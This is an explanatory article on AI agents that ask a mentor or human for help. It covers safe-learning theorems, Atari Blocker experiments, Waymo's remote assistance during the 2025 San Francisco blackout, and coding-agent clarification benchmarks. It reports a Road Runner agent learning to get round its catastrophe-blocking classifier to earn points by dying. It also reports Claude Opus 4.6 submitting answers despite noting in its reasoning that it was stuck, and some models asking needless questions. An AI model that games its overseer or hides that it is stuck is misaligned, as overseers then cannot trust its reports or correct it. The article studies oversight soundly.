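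Plaut and colleagues' second theorem states that regret and query rate both tend to zero if the agent knows a class of policies that includes the mentor's and one of these conditions holds:

- The class has a finite VC dimension, and the inputs are not too concentrated in any small region.
- The class has a finite Littlestone dimension. This is a stricter measure, and it allows an opponent to choose every input.

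The regret is then at most on the order of T^(−1/(2n+1)) log T, and the agent makes at most on the order of T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)) log T queries.

The algorithm gives each candidate policy in the class a weight and repeats these steps:

1. With a small fixed probability, ask the mentor. Lower the weight of every candidate that would have acted differently.
2. Otherwise, draw a candidate at random, favouring those with high weights, and see which action it proposes.
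3. Find the nearest stored input for which the mentor chose that same action. If it is further away than ε^(1/n), ask the mentor and store the answer.
4. If it is close enough, take the proposed action.

Suppose the threshold distance is 0.02 and a candidate proposes driving on at a gap of 0.50. The agent drives on if the mentor once did so at a gap of 0.49, but asks for help if the mentor has only done so at gaps above 0.80.

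The regret can't exceed the number of mistakes multiplied by the highest risk from any one mistake. The weights, set by a standard learning algorithm called Hedge, limit the number of mistakes. The distance check limits the risk from each one to L × ε^(1/n), because the mentor took the same action on a nearby input. With one input dimension and the researchers' choice of ε, the number of mistakes over T steps grows roughly as T^(1/3), while the risk from each falls as T^(−2/3). Ignoring constants and logarithms, a million steps would bring 100 mistakes, each with a risk of 1 in 10,000, for a total risk of about 1%.

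The random checks in step 1 cause most of the queries, about 100,000 in this example, and the distance check adds fewer. If the distance check triggers a query even though the proposed action was right, the input must be far from every stored input with the same answer. The range of inputs has room for only a limited number of points that far apart, which limits these queries. If the proposed action was wrong, the query counts towards the mistakes that Hedge limits.

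The same paper gives a simpler algorithm for one-dimensional inputs, with bounds that include the constants. The algorithm divides the range into short intervals, asks the mentor once in each and reuses the answer there. When many inputs have fallen in an interval, the algorithm splits it and asks in the half that has no answer yet. The table applies these bounds to inputs between 0 and 1, with L = 1, a mentor who changes action at a single point, and about T^(3/4) intervals at the start.

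| Steps | Queries, at most | Query rate, at most | Extra chance of catastrophe, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 158,000 | 16% | 0.4% |
| 1 billion | 28 million | 2.8% | 0.013% |

Asking for help can therefore keep the total risk low, at least in a simple problem, with a lower query rate in longer runs than in shorter ones. Within a run of the main algorithm, the random checks continue at the same rate until the end, so the mentor must remain available throughout.

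### Actions that change what comes next

The 2024 guarantee covers only survival, and it compares the agent and the mentor on the same series of inputs. But a car also has to get somewhere, and a wrong turn changes what it meets afterwards. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the approach to such tasks. Its agent collects rewards between 0 and 1, each state depends on the previous state and action, some changes are irreversible, and nobody resets the agent.

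The simplest example from Plaut and colleagues has two actions. One leads to Heaven, where the reward is high forever, and the other to Hell, where it is low forever. Judging an agent only by its choices in the states it reached would miss the mistake of going to Hell, since nothing it did there could make a difference. The researchers instead start the agent and a mentor in the same state, let them act separately and measure the agent's regret as the difference between their expected total rewards. If the reward per step is 1 in Heaven and 0 in Hell, an agent that goes to Hell on the first of 1,000 steps while the mentor goes to Heaven has a regret of 999.

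To build the agent, the researchers start with an algorithm that receives the right answer at every step and adapt it to learn only from randomly timed queries. They then add the distance check, which makes it avoid catastrophes. Finally, they prove that any algorithm guaranteed to avoid catastrophes in this general sense also earns nearly as much reward as the mentor.

The regret in this last stage has two parts. Action-based regret measures how much worse the agent's actions are than the mentor's in the states the agent reaches. State-based regret measures how much worse those states are than the ones the mentor would have reached. A wrong action can slightly raise the agent's chance of ending up in Hell, where it loses reward at every later step. State-based regret can therefore be up to T times the regret in the catastrophe problem. The catastrophe regret tends to zero, so the average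 loss of reward per step does too.

Regret and the number of queries both grow at most as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), ignoring constant and logarithmic factors. The bound on the query rate therefore falls as T^(−1/(2n+2)), which is very slow when the input has many dimensions.

| Input dimensions | Query rate over a million steps | Steps for a query rate of 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 10^4 |
| 3 | 18% | 10^8 |
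| 10 | 53% | 10^22 |

At ten decisions a second, 10^8 steps take about four months and 10^22 take about 30 trillion years. A camera image has far more than ten dimensions. These figures come from upper bounds with the constants left out, so a real agent might need far fewer queries, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it. Plaut and colleagues call their bounds "only barely sublinear" for large n and say the algorithm is not ready for practical use. They expect a set of recorded examples to help, because the agent would no longer have to cover the whole space of inputs with its own queries.

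### An ambulance at distance zero

Local generalization works in many ordinary situations. For example, a gap of 20 metres calls for much the same driving as a gap of 20.5. But the ambulance and the white car produce the same input x for the agent trained in the simulator, so it cannot tell them apart.

Suppose the agent asks for help beside a white car and the mentor answers "drive on". When the ambulance comes, its input is at distance zero from the stored input for the white car, so the agent treats the ambulance as familiar and drives on without asking, unless a random check falls on that step.

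This doesn't contradict the theorems. In both papers, the mentor's policy depends only on the input that the agent also observes, so the mentor takes the same action whenever the input is x. A mentor who drives on beside the white car also drives on beside the ambulance. The 2024 model lets the payoffs change from step to step, so the same action can be safe at one step and fatal at another. But the mentor would make the same fatal choice as the agent, so the agent's regret is zero.

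A person who sees the flashing lights would pull over, so their answers depend on something missing from x and the guarantee no longer applies. If there is an ambulance at 0.1% of steps and driving past it always ends in disaster, the agent again has a 37% chance of surviving 1,000 steps. Random checks at 10% of steps would raise this to only about 41%, even if every check beside an ambulance saved the car.

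Plaut and colleagues (2025) list the assumption of "total observability" among the limits of their work, along with the assumptions that the class of policies is known and distances are measured perfectly. They also discuss a milder problem. If the risk of cancer jumps once a spot on an X-ray exceeds 3 mm, spots of 3 mm and 3.1 mm are close in size but need different treatment. They answer that a better encoding of the image would put the two far apart, and that the agent only needs to measure distances in this encoding, not construct it.

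That answer works if the image contains the relevant information, but it can't help with the ambulance, because any encoding turns identical inputs into the same result.

The 2024 paper also proves that, without local generalization, an agent can be likely to cause a catastrophe even if it can tell all the inputs apart. The mentor takes one action in a single small section and the other action everywhere else, and any mistake is fatal. With 10,000 sections and 1,000 queries, the agent has about a 90% chance of never asking in the section that matters. That section comes up about 100 times over a million steps, so the agent's overall chance of a catastrophe is about 90%. The mentor's policy has a VC dimension of only 2, so having a simple, learnable policy isn't enough to prevent catastrophe.

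The positive theorems apply to an agent that observes everything the mentor's choices depend on, measures similarity correctly and can reach the mentor at every step. Even then, the agent is only about as safe as its mentor. Plaut and colleagues argue that high-stakes applications need a mentor who is almost always safe, and that it may be better to avoid an application if no such mentor exists.

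A blind-spot predictor could fill part of the gap by making the agent ask for help at x even when x looks familiar. But it would first need a report of an error at x, so someone would have to survive that error or catch it in time.

### Doing nothing when there is no mentor

In *Learning When Not to Learn*, Liaw and Plaut (2025) consider an agent that cannot ask for help. At each step, it either follows its existing policy or abstains. Abstaining always gives a reward of 0, while acting can earn at most 1 but lose any amount. The agent knows that its policy works on familiar inputs, and the reward for acting changes by at most L per unit of distance between inputs.

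Liaw and Plaut prove that caution is necessary. Suppose the reward for acting is 1 − L‖x‖, where ‖x‖ is the input's distance from familiar inputs. Suppose also that very distant inputs are common enough to make the average distance infinite. An agent that acts on the first step whatever the input then has an infinite expected loss from that step alone.

They also prove that no algorithm can guarantee an average regret that tends to zero if every input is very far from familiar ones. Acting might then always earn a reward of 1 or might be ruinous, and an agent that abstains never finds out which.

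Between these extremes, an agent can learn safely if its inputs all come from one fixed distribution. Liaw and Plaut's algorithm acts only within a trusted region around familiar inputs, and abstains where it already has evidence of harm. But this requires abstaining to always be safe, and a car that stops in front of an ambulance can block it.

### Four hours of watching Pong

The theorems assume that a mentor is always available. Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017), in *Trial without Error*, tried to remove the need for constant human supervision. A person watched an agent learn an Atari game from scratch and blocked every catastrophic action before it took effect, and the agent received a penalty for each blocked action. After about 4.5 hours, the researchers trained a classifier, the Blocker, to imitate the person's decisions. The Blocker then supervised the agent for another 12 to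 24 hours of training at full speed.

Deaths in Atari games do no real harm, so the researchers treated certain events as catastrophes. They chose events that a person with no skill at the game could prevent at the last moment, and slowed the games down to give the person time to react.

| Game | Catastrophe | Result under the Blocker |
|---|---|---|
| Pong | The paddle gets close to the bottom of the screen | No catastrophes |
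| Space Invaders | The agent shoots its own defensive barriers | No catastrophes |
| Road Runner | The agent loses a life on Level 1 | 0.0001 deaths per frame, compared with 0.005 without oversight |

The agent also learned to play well in Pong and Space Invaders. In Road Runner, the Blocker cut the death rate by a factor of 50, but the agent was still not safe. At a steady 0.0001 deaths per frame, the chance of surviving 10,000 frames is again 37%.

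An earlier Blocker for Road Runner failed much more badly. The agent could earn extra points by dying at the right moment and repeating the easy first level. The Blocker prevented this at first, but after 16 million frames the agent found a new way to do it, by running along the very top of the screen to the right-hand corner and waiting there for the Coyote to kill it. The death rate rose almost to the level without oversight.

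Saunders and colleagues think the Blocker failed because the unusual position looked different from the training images. They then spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the 20,000 labels and retrained it, which cut the average death rate from 0.002 to 0.0001 per frame. So wrong labels were at least part of the problem. A distance check might have helped too, since the agent in the theorems would ask for help in a corner that looks unlike every labelled image.

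The researchers also tested whether penalties alone would be enough. Once the person stopped blocking, an agent that received only penalties kept causing catastrophes at a low rate. In Pong, this was because the agent stopped receiving the penalty as it learned to avoid the bottom of the screen, and further training gradually made it forget what it had learned. Even after it had mastered the game, the probability it gave to a catastrophic action varied between one in a billion and 0.3. The Blocker therefore has to stay in place permanently. In Pong, it also worked with other agents, including one that had been trained to seek out catastrophes.

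### Safer agents make the overseer more expensive to train

Saunders and colleagues estimate the human labour with a simple formula:

C = t_human × ρ × N_cat.

C is the total time, t_human is the time a person needs per observation, N_cat is the number of catastrophes the Blocker needs as examples, and ρ is the number of observations per catastrophe. In Pong, a person needed 0.8 seconds per observation, the Blocker needed 120 examples, and one observation in 166 was a catastrophe. Multiplying these gives a total of a little over four hours.

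So little labour was needed because the untrained agent kept trying to do the wrong thing. Once it had learned to avoid the bottom of the screen, only about one observation in 100,000 was a catastrophe. Collecting 120 examples from such an agent would have taken 110 days of watching around the clock. The researchers estimate at least a year for Montezuma's Revenge, a game in which an agent may need 100 million frames to reach all the dangerous ledges.

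This is a problem for agents trained in a simulator. They already behave well nearly everywhere, so a supervisor would wait a long time to see an example of each blind spot, and the ambulance would be among the last.

Saunders and colleagues suggest calling the person only when the agent gets close to danger or enters an unfamiliar region, such as a new room in Montezuma's Revenge. They add that an algorithm for deciding when to call must never miss a new catastrophe. The later theorems give conditions under which such a rule works, but they don't solve the problem of dangers that look familiar.

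### Later attempts to reduce the labour

*Look Before You Leap* (2021) uses the same formula and reduces the waiting time. Its agents sometimes start close to an obstacle, and they receive no penalty for hitting it while the person is labelling, so they don't learn to avoid it too soon. Labelling took about 3 hours for two simple simulated tasks, PuckWorld and Reacher, and about 5 hours for Ant, a simulated walking robot. The only catastrophe was hitting the obstacle, which a person could judge in about 0.1 seconds. Both tricks require a designer who already knows where the danger is and can let the agent run into it, so they don't help find unknown blind spots on a real road.

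*Human-in-the-Loop Methods for Data-Driven and Reinforcement Learning Systems* (2020) concludes that learning from interventions does not by itself scale to environments that require millions of observations. It bases this conclusion on Saunders and colleagues' results, so it isn't independent evidence.

More recent systems keep a person available but are designed to need help less often. In *ARMADA* (2025), robots detect their own failures and share control with a human. After two rounds of further training, the human intervention rate fell by 23.3 percentage points, compared with 8.8 for an earlier system called Sirius. ARMADA started with a higher intervention rate than Sirius, so its rate had more room to fall.

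*UniIntervene* (2026) reports 57% fewer human interventions than HiL-SERL, another method that learns from human corrections, across five tasks with a real robot arm. The average success rate also rose by 8.6%. Both robot studies measure how much help the robots need, and *UniIntervene* also measures how often they succeed. Neither measure gives the chance of an error that can't be undone, since a robot that drops a towel can pick it up again.

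## Robotaxis and their remote staff in the 2025 San Francisco power cut

In most of these experiments, the helper looked after only one agent. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, has a few dozen remote staff for thousands of cars. On 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco put out traffic lights across much of the city, and Waymo's cars sent requests for help faster than the staff could answer them.

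### How a Waymo car asks for help

A car that meets an unusual arrangement of cones at a construction site might send a remote agent a question about which lane is closed. The agent sees live video from the car's cameras and a 3D picture of what the car has detected, and can rewind the video. According to Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024), the agent can then mark a lane as closed, ask the car to use a particular lane or, in the most complex cases, propose a path.

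The car's software does the driving throughout and can reject the agent's advice. In a February 2026 letter to Senator Edward Markey, Waymo's head of operations, Ryan McNamara, describes a car that delayed taking a suggested path because a cyclist was about to cross it. He writes that an answer takes "a matter of seconds" on average, and that the cars resolve the vast majority of requests themselves before an agent replies. After each answer, the agent returns to a shared pool and takes the next request from any car.

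This is asking for help rather than handing over control, because Waymo's staff can't steer the car. They come closest to steering with a tool that prompts a stopped car to creep off a fast road at 2 mph, but they had never used it outside training. Tesla's remote staff, by contrast, can drive a car at up to 10 mph. Philip Koopman, an engineering professor at Carnegie Mellon University, disputes how much the distinction matters in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*. He argues that supplying even one additional input can make someone a driver, and that a car waiting for advice may briefly no longer count as fully autonomous.

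A learned blind-spot predictor would make the car request help wherever past errors suggested that its choice was likely to be wrong, even if its confidence was high. Waymo's cars request help when a scene is ambiguous to the software, or when engineers have decided in advance that a type of scene needs a check. McNamara writes that a car may request help even if it could confidently proceed. A rule set by engineers can cover a danger that has never caused an accident, but it keeps triggering requests after the cars have learned to handle the situation, until someone changes it.

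### Waymo's explanation

The power cut began with a fire at a substation owned by the utility PG&E. Fortune (2025) reported that it affected 130,000 homes and businesses, nearly a third of PG&E's customers in the city. Some Waymo cars stopped in front of dark traffic lights with their hazard lights blinking. Others stopped in the middle of junctions, and drivers had to swerve around them.

Waymo published its explanation three days later in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). Its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where all drivers stop and take turns crossing. But a car may occasionally send remote staff a request to confirm that its choice is safe. Waymo had introduced these checks as a precaution early in its deployment, and they had worked in smaller power cuts. This time, so many requests arrived at once that a backlog formed, and some cars waited for answers in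 streets that were already congested. Waymo also reported that its cars successfully crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day.

At a city hearing in March 2026, Waymo's Chinmay Jain said that the cars had handled the early stages and that response times grew as the blackout continued into the evening. The Voice of San Francisco also reported that Waymo had not suspended the service sooner because it wanted passengers to reach their destinations and because PG&E's estimates of when the power would return were too optimistic. When Waymo suspended the service, it had the cars pull over and park, then brought them back to their depots in waves.

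### What the city found

Waymo gave the state regulator data showing 1,593 stoppages in the affected area. Each lasted at least two minutes, according to ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*, so the cars stood still for at least 53 hours in total. Waymo told The Voice of San Francisco that just over 800 cars entered the area between noon and 11 p.m., so some must have stopped more than once. Some accounts counted each stoppage as a separate car and reported more than 1,500 stalled cars.

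San Francisco's county transportation authority (SFCTA, 2026) reported that Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire. It counted at least 63 cars that people had to retrieve by hand, including at least two that emergency crews moved. A Waymo spokesperson told KQED that the company's roadside staff or tow trucks retrieved cars 62 times and that emergency crews moved a car in two cases.

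San Francisco's emergency dispatchers also had trouble reaching Waymo. They called its hotline for first responders 31 times, and one dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold, according to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) and other reports.

These findings confirm that the stalled cars did harm, but they don't independently confirm why the cars stalled. In January, a Waymo representative refused to give the regulator the number of stalled cars or a timeline, citing trade secrets (Axios, *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline*, 2026). At the March hearing, Waymo still declined to say how long the cars had blocked traffic. SFMTA, the city's transport agency, acknowledged that the city's records don't fully show the effect on emergency services either.

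The backlog is a plausible cause, because cars with pending questions did stand still, but it may not have been the only one. According to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025), the power cut also knocked out mobile phone networks, which the cars need to reach the staff. Waymo's December account mentions only the backlog. The remedy depends on how much each contributed, because extra staff can shorten a queue but can't restore a lost connection.

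### How the queue forms

A small pool of remote staff can be adequate on most days but far too small during a power cut. Suppose, using invented figures, that 800 cars each ask two questions an hour and each answer takes 30 seconds. Answering them all takes 48,000 seconds of work an hour, which keeps about 13 staff busy. If a power cut raises the rate to 20 questions per car an hour, the same cars need about 133 staff, nearly twice the roughly 70 that Waymo has on duty for its whole fleet.

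When there are too few staff, the cars wait. A waiting car sends no new questions, so the queue eventually stops growing. Suppose each car drives for three minutes after an answer before it sends another question. If all S staff are busy, they give 2S answers a minute, so each of the 800 cars receives one every 400/S minutes. The car drives for three of those minutes, so it waits 400/S − 3 minutes for each answer.

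| Staff available for the 800 cars | Time from question to answer | Cars waiting at any moment |
|---|---|---|
| 133 | 0.5 minutes | 114 |
| 70 | 2.7 minutes | 380 |
| 33 | 9.1 minutes | 602 |

The last row applies if the other 2,200 cars in a fleet of 3,000 still send two requests an hour each, which keeps 37 of the 70 staff busy. In that case, three quarters of the cars in the blackout are stopped, even though each request still takes only 30 seconds to answer.

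Having the cars request help less often can reduce delays as much as hiring more staff. If the cars drove for six minutes between requests instead of three, about 62 staff could answer every request without delay, so the 70 available would be enough to eliminate the queue in the second row.

An operator would see little warning of this on ordinary days. At two questions an hour each, 3,000 cars keep 50 staff busy on average. If the cars ask independently, that number typically varies by about 7 (the square root of 50), and more than 70 are needed less than 1% of the time. As more cars share the pool, the variation shrinks relative to the average. But this depends on the cars having separate reasons to ask, and a power cut gives hundreds of them the same reason at the same moment.

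### Was it a shared blind spot?

Evidence from the power cut supports the idea that agents with a shared reason to ask for help can all ask at once, when help is scarcest. The dark traffic lights gave Waymo's cars such a reason but were probably not a blind spot, since the cars had a suitable rule for them and, by the company's account, applied it successfully thousands of times. If most of the questions concerned junctions the cars could have crossed alone, the whole fleet deferred too much.

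By contrast, if every car mistook an ambulance for a white car and did not detect the error, the whole fleet would drive on and the staff would receive no questions. A good blind-spot predictor would replace those errors with questions, but it would also create a surge of them whenever many cars met the same blind spot at once. A company that installs a predictor therefore also needs a plan for such surges.

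The claim that help was scarcest is well supported, because the remote staff, the hotline and the people who could move a car all came under pressure on the same evening. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society pointed out that some stalled robotaxis were also blocking others, so staff might have to free particular cars first. That is difficult if the system handles each car's request separately.

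The decision rule also sets the penalty for asking too low if it includes only the car's own wait, because each question delays every car behind it in the queue. During a surge, a fleet therefore needs a higher threshold for asking than a single car would, or a way to put the most urgent questions first.

An operator can also take cars off the road before the queue of help requests grows. Zoox, a robotaxi company owned by Amazon, monitors how busy its remote staff are. It told Senator Markey in a letter that it will reduce the number of available cars, bring in more staff or transfer work to another centre when needed. In *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (2026), Gerardo Interiano writes that if a request from one of Aurora's driverless trucks went unanswered, the truck would carry out a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway. If a city's robotaxis did the same during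 a power cut, hundreds of cars would need somewhere to pull over at the same time.

### What Waymo changed

Waymo's main technical change was to give the cars information about regional power cuts so that they cross dark junctions "more decisively". A car at a junction can't observe by itself that the whole district has lost power. A dark signal could be a local fault or something blocking the camera's view, but a report of a regional power cut makes the cause much clearer.

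The change should reduce questions, but it also removes a check. Whether that is safe depends on how often the staff would have stopped a car from making a mistake. The 7,000 crossings are limited evidence, because even if none of them went wrong, the error rate could still be as high as about 1 in 2,300 (the upper limit at 95% confidence). Staff may also have confirmed some of the crossings, in which case the limit for unaided crossings would be higher.

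Waymo also told the city that it had revised its response to power cuts, given its hotline staff more training, and introduced a way to prioritise problems. It said it could bring in more people during major incidents, but its representative could not say how many it had hired.

The fire and emergency departments wanted their "avoid the area" notices to go directly into Waymo's software, so that cars would stay out of emergency zones. This would take up no remote staff, however many cars had to avoid an area. The day before the hearing, a Waymo car had blocked an ambulance on its way to a mass shooting in Austin, Texas. At the hearing, Waymo's representative would not commit to the proposal.

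### A wrong answer beside a school bus

A quick answer can also be wrong. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) has confirmed one case, described in the preliminary report *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), in which a Waymo car asked the right question but received the wrong answer.

On the morning of 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped in Austin to pick up children. Its red lights were flashing and its two stop arms were out, so Texas law required traffic to stop. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. Three other vehicles then passed the bus. The Waymo sent its remote staff the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" After a fourth vehicle had passed, an agent in Novi, Michigan, replied "No", and the Waymo drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. There was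 no collision, and the NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause of the incident.

The car was already doing the right thing, and asking for help made the outcome worse. For a stopped car, the decision rule should compare the probability of an error after asking (p_h) with the risk of staying where it is. Waiting for a school bus usually takes a minute or so, while passing one could kill a child. Waiting at a dark junction in a traffic jam does much more harm, so the best action without a reliable answer differs between the two situations.

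Waymo's cars can reject unsafe advice, but this one did not. *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), from the office of Senator Edward J. Markey, argues that the incident casts doubt on the companies' assurances that their software would ignore dangerous advice. This safeguard is easier to build for a suggested path than for an answer about what the car is seeing. A car can reject a path if its sensors detect a cyclist on it. But a car asks whether a bus has active signals because its own evidence is inconclusive, so it has less to check the answer against.

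It could still combine the two. Suppose the car's sensors give a 90% probability that the signals are active, and agents answer such questions wrongly 2% of the time. After a "No", Bayes' rule gives a remaining probability of

(0.9 × 0.02) / (0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.98) ≈ 0.16.

A one in six chance of illegally passing children is far too high, so the car should wait or ask a second agent. A second "No" would lower the probability to about 0.4% if the two agents' errors are independent, but they may not be, since both agents would see the same video. Asking a second agent also doubles the work, which is manageable for a single bus but would have made the queue during the power cut much longer.

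The senator's office asks whether the agent held a US driving licence and whether slow transmission had left them with outdated video. Much of the office's criticism concerns Waymo's staff in the Philippines, but this agent was in Michigan. Waymo says the typical one-way delay for its US centres is 150 milliseconds. That is too short to explain the agent's answer, because the stop arms were still out when the car drove past, but a longer interruption or a misjudgement could explain it.

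The January incident is part of a wider problem with school buses that appears to be the software's fault. Waymo recalled its cars in December 2025 after Texas officials reported at least 19 illegal passings since the start of the school year, according to The Star's *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026). The recall updated the software of 3,067 vehicles, but the January incident happened a month later. The NTSB is also investigating a passing on 25 March, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* (2026). The NTSB has described a wrong answer by remote staff only in the January case.

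### Staffing, query rates and regulation in 2026

The most recent staffing figures, from 17 February 2026, are in Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026). It reports about 70 agents on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or about 43 cars per agent. About half the agents are in the United States and half in the Philippines. The 70 include a US team that deals with collisions and emergency services, so fewer may be free for routine questions.

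Waymo has not disclosed how often its cars ask remote staff for help. All seven companies that Senator Markey questioned withheld this figure. McNamara writes that requests per mile have fallen, and that the raw number is a poor measure of performance because the cars resolve most requests before anyone answers.

The published figures allow a rough upper limit on how often remote staff answer questions from Waymo's cars. The cars drive about 4 million miles a week, and 70 agents provide 11,760 hours of work in that time. If each answer took 30 seconds and the agents never paused, they could answer 1.4 million questions, or about one every 2.8 miles. The true rate is presumably well below that. But a regulator could learn little about the next power cut from any average, and would need to know the highest number of requests the system has received in an hour and how long the slowest answers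 took.

Waymo's remote agents must pass a certification test for each type of request, and the company assesses them on correctness and handling time. An agent who makes a mistake loses the certification until they retrain. In 2025, the testing company TÜV SÜD audited the programme and found that it followed the industry's recommended practice. The audit examined training and daily operations, which don't show how a system will perform when demand rises tenfold.

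Senator Markey's report found no federal standards for remote assistance. A California law, AB 1777, required robotaxi companies to provide a phone line by 1 July 2026 on which emergency workers can reach a person within 30 seconds. This limit would address the 53 minutes on hold, but it does not apply to cars' requests to remote staff. The law also covers requests to keep cars out of emergency areas. After the power cut, Koopman told Insurance Journal (2025) that regulators should require proof that the cars could handle an earthquake.

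In November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles ordered Waymo to stop driving on the state's freeways (KTVU, *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'*, 2026). Waymo said the order followed recent encounters with construction zones on Highway 101. Remote advice, like a late handover, is of limited use in such places because a car at 65 mph travels about 290 metres in 10 seconds. McNamara writes that the requests for advice are not designed to help avoid collisions in real time.

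## Coding agents that must decide whether to ask the user

A coding agent is a language model that reads files, edits them and runs commands to carry out a written request. Its helper is normally the person who made the request. The agent can usually wait for an answer without harming anyone, whereas a robotaxi that waits can block an ambulance. But before it can ask, the agent has to notice that something is missing.

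*HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who wants to count the "quick pit stops" in a database. Neither the request nor the database defines "quick". An agent could pick 25 seconds as the cutoff, write a query that runs without an error and report a number. Nothing in the process would reveal that the user meant something else.

### A fact that only the user knows

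The pit-stop request fits the definition of a blind spot. One user may mean stops under 25 seconds and another may mean stops under 3 seconds, but both type the same words, so the agent cannot tell the two situations apart. Whichever cut-off it picks is wrong for one of them, and it may be as confident as the car beside the ambulance.

An answer helps a coding agent for longer than it helps a car, though. A remote helper's answer gets the car past one ambulance but doesn't teach it to recognise the next. When a user tells a coding agent "under 25 seconds", the cut-off becomes part of the text the agent works from, so the agent has the missing information for the rest of the task. An agent that stores the answer can also use it in later sessions. *Fewer Clarifications, Better Code* tests 12 language models on this, with and without the same user's history.

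An agent can make errors even when the request is clear. In *Structured Uncertainty guided Clarification for LLM Agents*, Suri, Mathur and colleagues separate uncertainty about what the user wants from uncertainty in the model's own predictions. If the agent knows the cut-off but writes a faulty query, asking the user what they meant won't fix the query.

Asking for information also differs from asking for permission. An agent that asks how short a pit stop must be to count as quick needs a fact, while one that asks whether it may delete a folder already has a plan and needs only approval. Waymo's cars made a similar request for approval when they asked staff to confirm their choices at dark traffic lights. Permission requests protect against damage, but they don't give the agent missing facts such as the cut-off for a quick pit stop.

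### Tests with details removed

*Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) measured how much asking the user questions helps coding agents. It used 500 real problem reports from open-source software, each with tests that check the repair. OpenAI's GPT-4o shortened every report to describe the general problem without the important details. A second copy of GPT-4o played the user. It had the full report and answered only from what it had been given. If the answer wasn't there, it replied that it didn't have the information.

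When the researchers required the agents to ask questions, all six models solved significantly more of the shortened problems, improving by up to 74% over working without questions. Some agents used the answers much better than others. Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of the success rate it had with the full reports, while Llama 3.1 70B reached 54%.

In a separate test, the agents could choose whether to ask questions. Each received either a full or a shortened report, and the researchers recorded whether it asked anything in its first three turns. The neutral instructions allowed questions if something was unclear, while the strong ones told the agent that its success depended on having all the details. Asking about a full report counts as a needless question, and not asking about a shortened one counts as a missed question.

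| Model | Neutral: needless | Neutral: missed | Strong: needless | Strong: missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 8% | 44% | 3% | 18% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 0% | 81% | 36% | 10% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 0% | 97% | 6% | 66% |
| DeepSeek-v2 | 30% | 31% | 4% | 94% |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 0% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 46% | 57% | 93% | 6% |

When encouraged more strongly to ask, Sonnet 3.5, Haiku and Llama missed fewer gaps but asked more needless questions, as if their threshold for asking had dropped. Llama ended up asking almost every time. DeepSeek missed more gaps but asked fewer needless questions, and Qwen never asked at all. Only Sonnet 4 improved on both measures, which means it became better at telling complete reports from incomplete ones.

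The test was also fairly easy because the shortened reports had lost most of their code and error messages, which made them look very different from the full ones. A realistic request may lack only one detail, which would probably be harder to notice.

Whether an agent asks also depends on what kind of information is missing. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) gave agents incomplete instructions for maintaining servers and other software infrastructure. The agents asked more often as the instructions became less specific about the target, such as which failed workspace to delete. Vagueness about the purpose had a less regular effect. An agent can list the possible targets and ask which one the user means, but it is harder to ask a good question about purpose without a list of possible answers. Over four increasing levels of vagueness about purpose, Claude Haiku 4.5 asked in 30%, 34%, 63%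 and 50% of runs.

Models also differed widely here. Haiku asked the user in 38% or 45% of all runs, depending on the software around it, while DeepSeek-v4 asked in 1.7% and went ahead with an action in 83%.

### Gaps that appear during the work

An agent may notice that it lacks information only after it has started a task. *HiL-Bench* has 300 tasks, half requiring a database query and half a change to a large piece of software. Trained annotators hid three to five necessary facts in each task, and the agent could ask for them at any time. A simulated helper supplied a fact if the question targeted it and otherwise replied that the question was irrelevant. A task counted as completed if at least one of three attempts succeeded.

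| Model | Database: all facts given | Database: must ask | Database: gaps found | Software: all facts given | Software: must ask | Software: gaps found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86% | 5% | 14% | 67% | 2% | 24% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86% | 17% | 23% | 67% | 1% | 27% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89% | 35% | 59% | 85% | 5% | 36% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 91% | 39% | 61% | 69% | 9% | 35% |

The drop in completed tasks exaggerates how much poor questions hurt performance in ordinary work. Trinh and colleagues kept only tasks that agents almost never passed by guessing, and an agent had to resolve every gap to pass. An agent with a 61% chance of finding each of four gaps would find all four in only 14% of attempts. The share of gaps found is a fairer measure, but even the best model missed about two in five gaps.

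The GPT models usually acted on a wrong belief without detecting that they lacked information. By contrast, in 45% of one group of its failures, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote in its reasoning that it was stuck but submitted an answer anyway. A better detector would help the GPT models, but Claude also needed a rule to ask the user when it noticed that it was stuck.

Claude found 61% of the gaps in the database tasks when it had access to the database, but only 11% when Trinh and colleagues had it ask its questions from the task text alone. An agent that asks all its questions at the start would miss most gaps of this kind.

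Asking early may work better for large commissions. *SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) contains 100 tasks built from Upwork freelance jobs worth at least $4,000 each. In the original conversations where further requirements emerged after the first request, an average of 69% of those requirements emerged in the first quarter of the recorded period. The agent therefore questioned a simulated client first, then had to build the software without further help.

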